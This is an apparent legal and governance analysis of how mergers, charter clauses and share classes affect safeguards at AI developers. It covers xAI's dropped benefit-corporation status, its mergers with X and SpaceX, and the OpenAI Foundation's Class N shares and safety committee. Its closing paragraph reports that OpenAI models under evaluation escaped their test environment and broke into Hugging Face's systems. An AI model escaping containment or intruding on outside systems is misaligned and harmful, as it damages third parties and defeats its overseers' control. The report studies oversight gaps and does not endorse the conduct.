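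| D merges into B's subsidiary | Often, depending on the wording | Yes, if the clause covers mergers and successors |
| D merges into a sister company with the same owner | Possibly, as at Novelis | Usually no |

An internal reorganisation can therefore breach a software licence without giving a lender the right to repayment. A sale to a competitor can give the lender that right and leave the licence unbreached. A supplier that cares about both which company is its customer and who controls that company needs a clause on transfers and a clause on changes of control.

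### Why a merger can remove a special share's rights

The founder of D could try to abolish the trust's special share by amending D's charter. Delaware's statute on amendments gives a class of shares its own vote when an amendment would harm the class's special rights, so the trust could block it. But a merger agreement can also convert or cancel shares, and the merger statute gives the class no such vote.

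Under Delaware's doctrine of independent legal significance, a company that follows the statutory rules for one type of transaction need not satisfy the rules for another, even if both have the same result. Courts therefore don't require a vote just because the other statute would have required one. Judges reason similarly about contracts. Parsons cited a 2011 case, Fletcher v. ION, in which an investor had a right to consent to one deal structure. The company used a different structure, and the court held that the right didn't apply.

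In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), Chancellor Allen applied the doctrine to preferred shares, which have special rights set out in the company's charter. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock and planned to acquire the rest through a merger. BHC, a Chris-Craft subsidiary, held 15.2 million preferred shares in Warner, which the merger would replace with preferred shares in Time. For the purposes of the ruling, both sides assumed that the merger would leave BHC worse off.

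Warner's charter could not be "amend[ed], alter[ed] or repeal[ed]" in a way that harmed the holders of these preferred shares without the consent of two-thirds of the shares. BHC argued that it was entitled to a vote because the merger would be followed by an amendment deleting the old shares from the charter. Allen disagreed, reasoning that the harm came from converting the shares and that the later amendment only updated the charter to reflect this. Another clause gave the holders a vote on certain mergers, which suggested that the drafters had chosen not to require one for others.

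Nine years later, a few extra words changed the outcome. Avatex, a financially troubled company, created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the name Avatex. The preferred shareholders would exchange their shares for about 73% of Xetava's common stock, and Xetava's charter would contain none of their protections. The holders who sued said the preferred shares already accounted for all of Avatex's value.

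In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Chief Justice Veasey (1998) held that Avatex's merger needed the consent of one series of its preferred shareholders. Two-thirds of that series had to approve any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Avatex argued that this clause applied only if it survived the merger with an amended charter. But every company in a consolidation disappears, along with its charter, so that reading would have made the word "consolidation" pointless.

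The holders had also argued that the Warner merger had a real business purpose and theirs was only a device to strip their rights. Veasey refused to distinguish the cases on that ground and relied on the wording alone. He set out what future drafters could expect:

- A vote on "amendment, alteration or repeal" gives no vote on a merger.
- Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives a vote if the merger removes the protections and harms the holders.
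- A vote on "any merger" applies more widely still.

The middle version may be too weak for a trust. The Avatex holders accepted that they would have no class vote if a merger paid them cash, so the court didn't have to rule on that situation. An investor who is forced out for cash at least gets the value of the shares, but a trust's special share may have no economic value. A trust would be unwise to rely on persuading a court that it has a vote in a cash merger, and a veto over any merger would avoid that argument.

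D's trust has another defence, since it elects three of the five directors who would have to approve an ordinary merger. A Delaware short-form merger can remove that defence, because it lets a parent absorb its subsidiary by a decision of the parent's own board. The parent must own at least 90% of each class of shares entitled to vote on a merger. According to Potter Anderson's *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a contractual right to approve mergers doesn't make preferred shares with no vote a voting class for the 90% test.

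Suppose the founder has put H, the holding company, above D, so that H owns all the ordinary shares. If D's charter lets the special share only elect directors, H meets the test of owning at least 90% of every class that can vote on a merger, and H's board could absorb D without the approval of D's directors. H fails that test if the special share has a class vote on mergers. If the share instead has a contractual right of approval, H passes the test but still needs the trust's consent.

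### Creating a holding company without a vote

H could also have become D's parent through section 251(g), the Delaware shortcut described at Step 1, which would convert the trust's special share into a share in H with the same rights. Because H's charter must match D's, H would also have to be a PBC if D were one.

The shortcut has other limits. D may merge only with a subsidiary it wholly owns, and D must have wholly owned H from the day H was formed until the merger. Both D and H must be Delaware corporations, so the founder can't use this shortcut to put a Nevada parent above D. D's board must also determine that the exchange is free of federal income tax for D's shareholders.

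When a merger puts a company under a new holding company, the Delaware Code lets shareholders who could already bring a derivative claim, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, keep that right. In an ordinary merger, shareholders usually lose it once they no longer hold their old shares. Without this rule, a board facing such a lawsuit could get rid of it by creating a holding company.

None of these conditions protects lenders or licensors. The statute lets D merge "with or into" its subsidiary, so D may disappear and be replaced by a successor, which could then lose a licence like the one Novelis lost. D's lawyers can avoid this by making D the survivor, but the arrival of a new parent may still trigger a literally worded change-of-control clause.

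The conditions also do not prevent changes to H's charter after the merger. H's shareholders can vote the next day to give the founder ten votes a share. But the trust has gained a special share in H, where that decision is made, and three of the five directors whose approval an amendment needs.

### What vote ends PBC status?

When Delaware introduced public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, a company needed the support of two-thirds of its shares to stop being one. The rule covered both charter amendments that removed the public purpose and mergers that turned PBC shares into shares in an ordinary company, so a founder could not avoid the two-thirds requirement by using a merger instead of an amendment.

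The legislature repealed the special vote in 2020. Under the ordinary rules that now apply, an amendment or a merger needs approval by the board and a majority of the outstanding votes. Becoming a PBC originally took 90% of the shares, then two-thirds from 2015, and now takes a majority as well. Making PBC status easier to leave was meant to make companies less reluctant to adopt it.

The change matters most for a controller with more than half the votes but less than two-thirds, like the founder with 52.6% in the earlier 100-share company. A founder with 81% could outvote everyone under either rule.

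A charter can restore the two-thirds vote, but after Warner it should say that the vote also applies to mergers and conversions. For the same reason, the wording on mergers in OpenAI's undertakings to state attorneys general matters as much as its promise to remain a PBC. The directors' balancing duty also applies when they decide whether to give up PBC status, but it is a weak obstacle.

Control of D can pass to a company that is not a PBC without any vote to end D's PBC status. If D's shareholders swap their shares directly for shares in H, as in the founder's first plan, H can be an ordinary company. D remains a PBC with the same public purpose, but H's directors have no duty to pursue that purpose when they decide where to build the next model.

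### Moving to Nevada or Texas

The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs the company's relations with its directors and shareholders, wherever its offices are. A Delaware company can change which state's law applies by converting into a Nevada or Texas corporation. It remains the same company with the same owners, so the conversion normally involves neither an assignment nor a change of control.

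Since 2022, the Delaware Code has required only a majority of the outstanding votes for a conversion, unless the charter requires more. Before then, every shareholder had to agree. A conversion raises the Warner problem again, because the new charter may lack protections that were in the old one. The charter of Trade Desk, an advertising company, required a supermajority for certain amendments. When the company planned a move to Nevada, a shareholder argued that this requirement applied, but the Court of Chancery held in Trade Desk (2024) that it did not cover a conversion. A trust that wants a veto over such a move should therefore have the word "conversion" in its clause.

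Nevada law imposes weaker duties on directors and controlling shareholders. According to The D&O Diary (2026), directors and officers there are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law. A controlling shareholder's duty is essentially not to use undue influence to cause a breach of duty that gives the controller a material benefit other shareholders don't share. If a committee of disinterested directors approves a conflicted deal, the law presumes no breach.

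Texas, where SpaceX was incorporated when it bought xAI, has also made shareholder lawsuits harder. A 2025 statute lets listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders bringing a derivative claim. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, 3% is $45 billion of stock. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but few groups of ordinary investors could reach that amount.

Texas law also allows a "merger" that divides one company into several and allocates its assets and debts among them. Under the statute, as published on FindLaw, this happens without "any transfer or assignment having occurred". If the merger plan allocates a debt to one of the companies, the statute generally frees the others from it. A Texas developer could try to put its weights in one company and its obligations in another, then argue that it had transferred nothing. Creditors could still challenge the division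 as a fraud on them, and a contract can explicitly forbid this kind of merger.

Delaware's courts have made it easier for companies to leave for a friendlier state. In 2023 the boards of TripAdvisor, the travel website, and its parent approved moves to Nevada. The proposal would have failed without the votes of the controlling shareholder, Gregory Maffei, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025). Other shareholders sued, saying that Maffei and the directors were protecting themselves from future lawsuits. A Chancery judge agreed that the move needed close review.

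The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in Maffei v. Palkon in February 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged any existing or threatened litigation that the move would help the defendants avoid. The benefit to the defendants was therefore too speculative to justify anything stricter than the usual deference to directors. Under this reasoning, a controller who moves before planning any contested deal is in a strong position, but one who moves to escape a lawsuit over a particular deal may still have to defend the decision.

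### How far the law restrains controllers

Directors owe fiduciary duties to a company and its shareholders. They must act with care and put the company's interests before their own. A controlling shareholder may also owe these duties. Courts normally apply the business judgment rule, under which they don't second-guess an informed and disinterested decision. But if a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, Delaware courts may apply entire fairness review, which requires the defendants to prove that the process and the price were fair.

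JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court and Applies Business Judgment Review* reads Maffei as limiting the entire fairness test to deals that give the controller a material benefit other shareholders don't share. A few weeks later, in March 2025, the legislature limited the test further by amending section 144 of the Delaware Code. Before the amendment, a controller needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the disinterested shareholders to avoid the test. Now either is enough for most deals, though a controller who buys out the other shareholders still needs both.

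The amendment also defines a controlling shareholder as someone who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes and enough managerial power to match a majority owner. Judges could previously find control below a third. In 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Musk, with about 22% of Tesla's votes, controlled the company for the purposes of his pay deal. The Delaware Supreme Court later restored the pay package because it thought cancellation was the wrong remedy, not because it rejected the finding of control.

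Under this definition, Developer D's founder, who has 30% of the votes, can't be a controlling shareholder at Step 1, even if everyone at the company follows the founder's orders. The trust qualifies because it chooses three of the five directors. When H's shareholders later vote on giving the founder ten votes a share, the rules on controllers still don't apply to the founder, although rules on conflicted directors might. The controller rules apply only after that vote, once the founder has 81% of the votes.

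These rules would catch some abuses. If H bought an overpriced data centre from the founder's private company, H's other shareholders would lose money and could sue. The founder would have to show that a proper committee or a shareholder vote had approved the purchase, or that it was fair.

They do much less about Step 3, where H builds the next model in its subsidiary E and leaves D with the old ones. H's shareholders own both companies in the same proportions, so they lose nothing when the work moves. Fairness review compares what shareholders gave up with what they received, and here there may be no difference. The trust loses influence over the new model, which also harms anyone who was relying on the trust to use that influence.

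### Who can sue?

A party to a contract can enforce it, and a shareholder can enforce the rights attached to its shares, but outsiders usually can't do either. Meso had signed a consent attached to Roche's patent licence, but that didn't let it enforce the licence. Its second claim was that Roche was selling products for uses the licence didn't allow. Potter Anderson's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* reports that, after a trial, the Court of Chancery dismissed this claim because Meso wasn't a party to the licence and had no standing to enforce its limits.

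The trust in D is a shareholder, so it could sue if someone ignored its right to elect directors or approve a merger. It could also bring a derivative claim for harm to D, but any damages would go to D and so mostly benefit H and the founder. An order stopping a deal would be more useful to the trust.

If D is a PBC, the statute alone does not let the trust sue to enforce D's public purpose. A shareholder needs 2% of the shares to bring that kind of claim, and the trust holds less than 1% because D has 100 ordinary shares and the trust owns only the one special share. Once H, which the founder controls, holds all the ordinary shares, it is the only shareholder large enough to sue. The trust's directors could still argue for the public purpose at board meetings, and D's charter could give the trust a contractual right to enforce it.

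Members of the public are even less able to challenge a reorganisation. Someone worried about an unsafe model has no contract with the developer about who controls the company, and the PBC statute gives them no claim. Buying a share in a listed developer would let them sue over some breaches of duty, but only on behalf of the company or its shareholders, whose interests may favour an early release. If the model injures them, they can sue for the injury under ordinary law. To challenge a reorganisation before any injury occurs, they would usually have to persuade someone with standing, such as a large shareholder or an attorney general who holds enforceable promises from the company, to act.

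## What happened to safeguards when xAI merged with X and then SpaceX?

xAI got a new parent company in March 2025 and another in February 2026, and Elon Musk controlled it throughout. Lenders and outside investors each had protections that these mergers might have set off or removed. The protection meant for the public had gone before either merger took place.

### xAI gives up its public purpose

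The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) dates the formation of X.AI Corp., the original xAI, to 9 March 2023. The company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, and its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of its progress and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

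xAI dropped this status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported. Few people seem to have noticed. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation, and that same month Musk's lawyer described it as one in a court filing against OpenAI. The change became known later in 2025, after the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings and CNBC reported on them. According to Dailymotion's summary of the CNBC report, experts said xAI had never published the impact reports expected of such a company.

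Such a change normally needs approval from the board and the shareholders, but the press accounts don't report who voted. Musk controlled xAI before and after, so a change-of-control safeguard would not have helped. If xAI had been required to announce the change, investors, employees and the public would at least have learned of it a year earlier.

### March 2025: one parent for xAI and X

On 28 March 2025, xAI combined with X, formerly Twitter, in an all-share deal that valued X at $33 billion. X still carried most of the debt from Musk's $44 billion purchase of it in 2022. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* inferred from Nevada filings that a new holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., had been placed above the two businesses.

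According to SpaceX's prospectus, each share in X's parent became 2.776 shares of the same class in the new company, and each X.AI Corp. share became one. Holders of high-vote shares therefore kept their extra votes in the new company. Before the merger, X already owned 250 million of X.AI Corp.'s Series A preferred shares, a quarter of those issued, and each carried ten votes.

The merger gave X a new ultimate parent, but X's lenders don't appear to have objected. In April 2025, a month after the merger, X borrowed another $1.2 billion on the same terms as a February loan and used the money to pay off older debt. According to SpaceX's accounts, X was complying with its main loan covenants at the end of the year.

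### February 2026: SpaceX buys the parent

The purchase had two steps, set out in SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026).

1. K2 Merger Sub Inc., a new SpaceX subsidiary in Nevada, merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which survived as a subsidiary of SpaceX. This was a reverse triangular merger.
2. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into another new SpaceX subsidiary, K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. The LLC survived and took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

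xAI's operating companies continued, but the holding company that investors had owned ceased to exist, so news reports that xAI survived as a subsidiary are only partly right. CNBC obtained Nevada records that list SpaceX as the managing member of the holding company's replacement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*.

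Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares. High-vote xAI shares became SpaceX Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and all others became Class A shares, which carry one. Current and former xAI staff could instead take $75.46 in cash per xAI share, equivalent to $526.59 per SpaceX share.

The extra step was taken for tax reasons. The agreement cites a 2001 ruling by the US tax authority under which two mergers of this kind can count as one direct merger. TaxProf Blog, which had guessed the structure before the agreement became public, pointed out that this treatment makes it easier to pay some shareholders in cash without making the whole deal taxable.

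### Who had to agree?

The parties signed on Saturday 31 January and closed on Monday 2 February. xAI's "sole director" approved the deal on its behalf. That director was presumably Musk, since SpaceX's prospectus describes him as a director of xAI before the merger. He also signed the agreement as xAI's president.

The merger needed a majority of SpaceX shareholders' votes. At xAI, it needed a majority of all votes and, separately, a majority of the votes held by preferred shareholders. The share counts in SpaceX's merger agreement suggest that this separate vote did not protect the investors who had funded xAI.

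xAI had 750 million Series A preferred shares outstanding, with ten votes each, and about 1.29 billion other preferred shares with one vote each. Series A therefore cast 7.5 billion of the 8.79 billion preferred votes, or 85%. At their issue prices, these shares had brought in less than 2% of the money raised from preferred shares. If xAI's Class B common shares also had ten votes each, Series A alone had about 68% of all the votes in the company.

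The agreement doesn't name the Series A holders. But SpaceX accounted for the merger as one between companies under common control, and Musk could hardly have controlled xAI's votes without a large part of the Series A stock. If he held most of it, he could have carried both xAI votes alone.

The deal did not depend on approval by an independent committee or by shareholders other than Musk. TaxProf Blog reported that it went ahead without consulting all investors and without an investment bank's opinion on whether the price was fair. The D&O Diary argued that Musk gained from closing while both companies were private, because a listed company would have faced pressure to provide both and to disclose how its board decided.

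Nevada law gave xAI shareholders who hadn't consented to the merger a right to demand the fair value of their shares in cash, but that right didn't let them stop the merger. xAI's successor had until ten days after closing to notify them of the right.

### Did the merger structure avoid a change of control?

Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, published three days after closing, cited unnamed people familiar with the deal who said the two-step structure had let SpaceX buy xAI without triggering the terms of xAI's debt. About $12 billion of that debt came from X, and the combined company had borrowed at least $5 billion more.

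The bond and loan contracts do not appear to be public. SpaceX's prospectus summarises the interest rates, guarantors and early-repayment charges on xAI's debts, but its summaries contain no change-of-control terms. The claim can still be tested against the kinds of clause lenders use.

xAI's $2 billion loan went to X.AI LLC, which X.AI Corp. wholly owned, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*. X.AI LLC also issued the bonds, together with a sister company. Both X.AI LLC and X.AI Corp. sat below the holding company that SpaceX bought, and neither took part in the mergers.

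| Possible clause in X.AI LLC's debt | Would SpaceX's purchase set it off? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| X.AI LLC gets a new direct owner | No | X.AI Corp. still owned it |
| Anyone gains most of the votes at any level, with Musk and his affiliates exempt | Probably not | Musk controlled SpaceX, so it was his affiliate |
| The same clause without the exemption | Yes | SpaceX went from a small stake in the parent to all of it |
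| X.AI LLC merges or sells substantially all its assets | No | It did neither |

The answers would be the same if SpaceX had bought all the holding company's shares directly or merged with it without using subsidiaries, because either route would have given xAI the same new owner. The structure could have mattered only for a contract that bound the holding company itself, and the second step eliminated that company anyway.

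The permitted-holder exemption is a much better explanation. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters that the exemption covered "the principal investor and its affiliates", meaning Musk, and so presumably SpaceX. Reuters accepted that this would probably have protected the companies in a traditional merger too, but also cited analysts who said the structure "fully ensured" there was no change of control. It is hard to see how the structure could have ensured this without seeing the contracts. Woodruff's description is the best public evidence of their terms, and on that description the exemption is what prevented a change of control.

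Keeping xAI as a separate subsidiary helped protect SpaceX from lawsuits and investigations aimed at X, because a parent does not usually become liable for its subsidiary's existing debts. SpaceX has chosen to give up some of that protection. xAI's subsidiaries lease computing equipment from Valor, an investment firm, under three contracts worth $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

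The merger triggered at least one contract right. xAI had issued a customer warrants (rights to buy shares) that were due to vest gradually as payments came in under a related agreement. When the merger closed, an acceleration clause turned all of them into SpaceX shares at once. The warrants covered only 54,705 xAI shares, worth about $4.1 million at the merger price, but they show that the deal could trigger a clause that did not exempt Musk's companies.

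Tax law has its own ownership test, which also favours a buyer with the same owner. The test limits a company's use of past losses to reduce its taxes if its ownership shifts by more than 50 percentage points. TaxProf Blog suggested that Musk's stakes in both companies might keep the merger below that threshold.

### The lenders did well

On one reading of the two mergers, control never changed hands and no lender lost anything. The prices of the $3 billion of bonds that xAI issued in 2025, at 12.5% interest, support this. The bonds traded at 107 cents on the dollar before news of the SpaceX merger, rose to 111 after Reuters reported the talks, and reached 113.5 two days after the deal closed. Investors evidently preferred xAI as a borrower once it belonged to SpaceX.

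Change-of-control clauses in bonds commonly let investors sell the bonds back to the company at 101 cents on the dollar after a change of control. If xAI's bonds had such a clause, an investor who could sell them in the market for 107 cents or more would have had no reason to use it. The exemption would have mattered more if a weaker Musk company had bought xAI, because lenders might then have wanted their money back but been unable to demand it.

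On 2 March 2026, a month after the merger, Bloomberg's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that X and xAI would repay all their outstanding debt anyway. xAI's bondholders were due to receive about 117 cents on the dollar because they had expected to collect interest for at least two years, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk's X, xAI plan to repay US$17.5 billion in debt*. On $3 billion of bonds, that is a premium of roughly $510 million, compared with $30 million at 101 cents. The larger premium came from the terms on early repayment, which had nothing to do with control.

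SpaceX arranged a short-term loan of up to $20 billion for the repayment, according to Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*. The loan's interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March, and SpaceX later sold $25 billion of bonds to refinance, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

The refinancing also replaced loans to X and xAI with one at the SpaceX level. A change-of-control clause in the new loan would most naturally cover a change in control of SpaceX. If SpaceX sold xAI, its lenders might have to rely on a clause about asset sales instead.

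### What did everyone else lose?

The other reading is right that outside shareholders, the public and xAI's board lost power and that no safeguard was triggered, but the mergers caused less of this loss than one might expect.

Outside shareholders did lose voting power. Just before the SpaceX merger, xAI's low-vote shares carried about 21% of its votes, again assuming ten votes per Class B share. The SpaceX shares that replaced them carried less than 3% of SpaceX's votes, based on the May 2026 share count. Preferred shareholders also lost their separate vote on mergers and their right to be paid before common shareholders in a liquidation.

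But 21% could not have outvoted Musk, and Series A dominated the preferred vote. The right to be paid first had little value at the merger price either. The latest investors had paid $75.46 for each Series E share, exactly what the deal valued it at, and earlier investors had paid less. Many shareholders have since done very well. Bloomberg's *Twitter Backers' Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026) reported that Musk's co-investors in Twitter stood to make nearly 200% on their money, so the mergers were a good deal for them even though they gave up votes.

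xAI's separate board had only one member, so its loss matters less than it sounds. SpaceX is the managing member of X.AI Holdings LLC and has several directors, so more people now oversee xAI. But those directors also oversee other businesses, and Musk can replace most of them.

The public lost the most, and that loss came in 2024, when xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status. The mergers only made the loss harder to reverse, because anyone who wanted xAI to have a public purpose again would now have to persuade SpaceX.

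### June 2026: the stock listing

SpaceX (2026) completed its stock listing on 15 June after selling 638,888,888 Class A shares, including all the extra shares its banks could buy. According to the prospectus, a sale of that size would leave Musk with about 82.3% of the voting power.

Under the charter that came with SpaceX's listing, Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk holds about 93% of the Class B votes, so he can choose most of the board, a power that Anthropic gives to a trust. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Class B shareholders must also approve certain mergers and any change to their rights.

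Class B shares lose their extra votes when their owner sells them or signs away control over how they are voted, with exceptions for family members, certain trusts and other permitted holders. This prevents an outsider from gaining Musk's control just by buying his shares, but Musk could sell most of his shares and still keep control. Other people own a few hundred million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk could elect most of the board by holding slightly more Class B shares than they do, which would be less than 4% of all SpaceX shares. He has not sold down to that level, but the charter would allow it. Doing so would not trigger a change-of-control clause that applies only when someone else gains more than half the votes.

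The listing also brought some new checks. SpaceX planned to have its audit committee review deals above $120,000 with directors, executives and large shareholders, and to bar committee members from voting on their own deals. But some deals are pre-approved, and SpaceX can opt out of certain Nasdaq governance rules because it has a controlling shareholder.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

At the time of the merger, X was under investigation in Europe over accusations that its chatbot Grok had spread sexualised fake images of real women and children. X said it had taken steps to prevent this. The investigation concerned what the product did, not who owned the company.

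The merger could draw scrutiny from other agencies. Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* reported that NASA, the Defense Department and US intelligence agencies, which all have contracts with SpaceX, have some authority to review mergers for security risks. The D&O Diary expected shareholders to challenge the price and the approval process once SpaceX had public investors. These were predictions from February 2026, and they don't show that anyone has sued or opened an inquiry.

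A lawsuit would be difficult. Former xAI shareholders would have to rely on Nevada law, which imposes weak duties on directors and controllers, and SpaceX shareholders would have to rely on Texas law. Many of the people with the most reason to complain about the price have made large gains. The merger agreement gives no rights to outsiders, so an outsider who objected to xAI's loss of its public purpose could not sue under it.

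## Does the OpenAI nonprofit's control survive restructuring and a stock listing?

xAI had dropped its public purpose before SpaceX bought it, so nobody with a duty to the public had a say in that deal. At OpenAI, somebody still does. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to choose the company's directors when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written commitments about that power. But the Foundation controls less than it used to, and its own board could give up much of what is left.

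### What the nonprofit lost and kept

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit managed this subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above a cap on what investors could earn.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business by itself. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pay for charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control over how AGI develops was so central to the charity's purpose that giving it up would breach its duty to the public. The campaign's organisers include a former OpenAI employee and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology,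 the group that found xAI's filings.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but it did not concede its critics' case. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits and labour leaders contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, had prompted the change of plan.

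The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. This comparison draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | In all decisions | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Managed it | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
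| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Profits above the cap | All to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, by 2023 reports | About $30 billion, or 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI. The new agreement dropped that exclusion. Microsoft can also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI is verified or 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

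It is harder to say whether the nonprofit is financially better off. It now gets $26 of every extra $100 in the company's value, whereas it used to get little below the cap and everything above it. The old terms would have been worth more if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, and the new ones are worth more in most other cases. The warrant narrows the gap by giving the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the number of shares, so outsiders can't work out the break-even point. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

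OpenAI says it restructured because it needs ordinary shares to raise capital and attract staff. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the result as the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, considered the outcome contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal. It also thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before, because they can now enforce specific promises as well as general charity law.

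### The Class N shares

The Foundation's power over the board comes from its special Class N shares. The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the nonprofit signed in return for the state's promise not to object to the restructuring.

Paragraph 2 gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also the power to remove them, though without the word "sole". Both powers last only while the nonprofit holds the Class N shares, and the board decides whether to give those shares up.

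Paragraph 7 adds six approval rights on the same condition. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
- agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in most charters includes a sale of the company, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- issue or create shares that vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock
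- change its charter or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

The merger wording resembles the clause that protected Avatex's preferred shareholders, so a merger that cancelled the Class N shares or stripped them of their powers should need the Foundation's approval. The word "disproportionately" doesn't weaken this protection much, because only the Foundation has those powers to lose. The word matters more for changes that hurt all shareholders equally. For example, if the PBC became a Nevada corporation and the Class N powers carried over, every shareholder would find it harder to sue, but the last approval right probably wouldn't apply.

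The Class B exception lets the PBC pay for acquisitions with new Class B shares, and authorise more of them, without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation would still appoint every director, but each such acquisition would shrink its 26% stake. That stake helps it protect directors whom other shareholders want to remove.

The largest gap is that the approval rights restrict only what the PBC does. If OpenAI's other shareholders swapped their shares for shares in a new holding company, H, as Developer D's shareholders did, H could build the next model in a sister company of the PBC without triggering those rights.

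As at D, the PBC's directors could refuse to hand over existing weights and computing contracts. Here, selling material assets would also need the Foundation's approval, and the PBC's charter may also restrict share transfers. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI is planning such a move, but the memorandum doesn't rule it out.

### What the safety committee can stop

Paragraphs 8 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. Unlike the approval rights, these paragraphs don't depend on the Class N shares, so the committee should keep its authority even if the Foundation gives up the shares.

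Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's charter to make directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This is much stricter than a PBC's usual balancing duty. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of that phrase. Releasing a powerful model is clearly a safety issue, but a Pentagon contract could be classified as either safety or business, and whoever classifies it also decides whether the directors may consider profit.

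Paragraph 9 lets the committee oversee the safety practices of "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" in developing and deploying models. It also requires a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety decisions. OpenAI must promptly send the contract and any material amendments to the attorney general, but can amend it without the attorney general's agreement. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority is public.

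"The Corporation" appears to mean the nonprofit, because the phrase comes from a resolution by its board. The PBC and its subsidiaries are therefore covered while the nonprofit controls them. H and its new subsidiary wouldn't be covered, nor would a joint venture in which OpenAI held a minority stake.

The committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it has no evident authority to stop Microsoft from releasing one that Microsoft built with OpenAI's methods. Microsoft owned about 27% of the PBC when the restructuring closed, and the UK's merger authority has examined its influence over OpenAI, but the nonprofit doesn't control Microsoft.

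Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, off the PBC's board but lets him attend its meetings and see its papers. Paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to this authority.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the nonprofit's control has practical effect, but the testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain doesn't specify which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or whether they came after the restructuring.

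In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could have intervened before any release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

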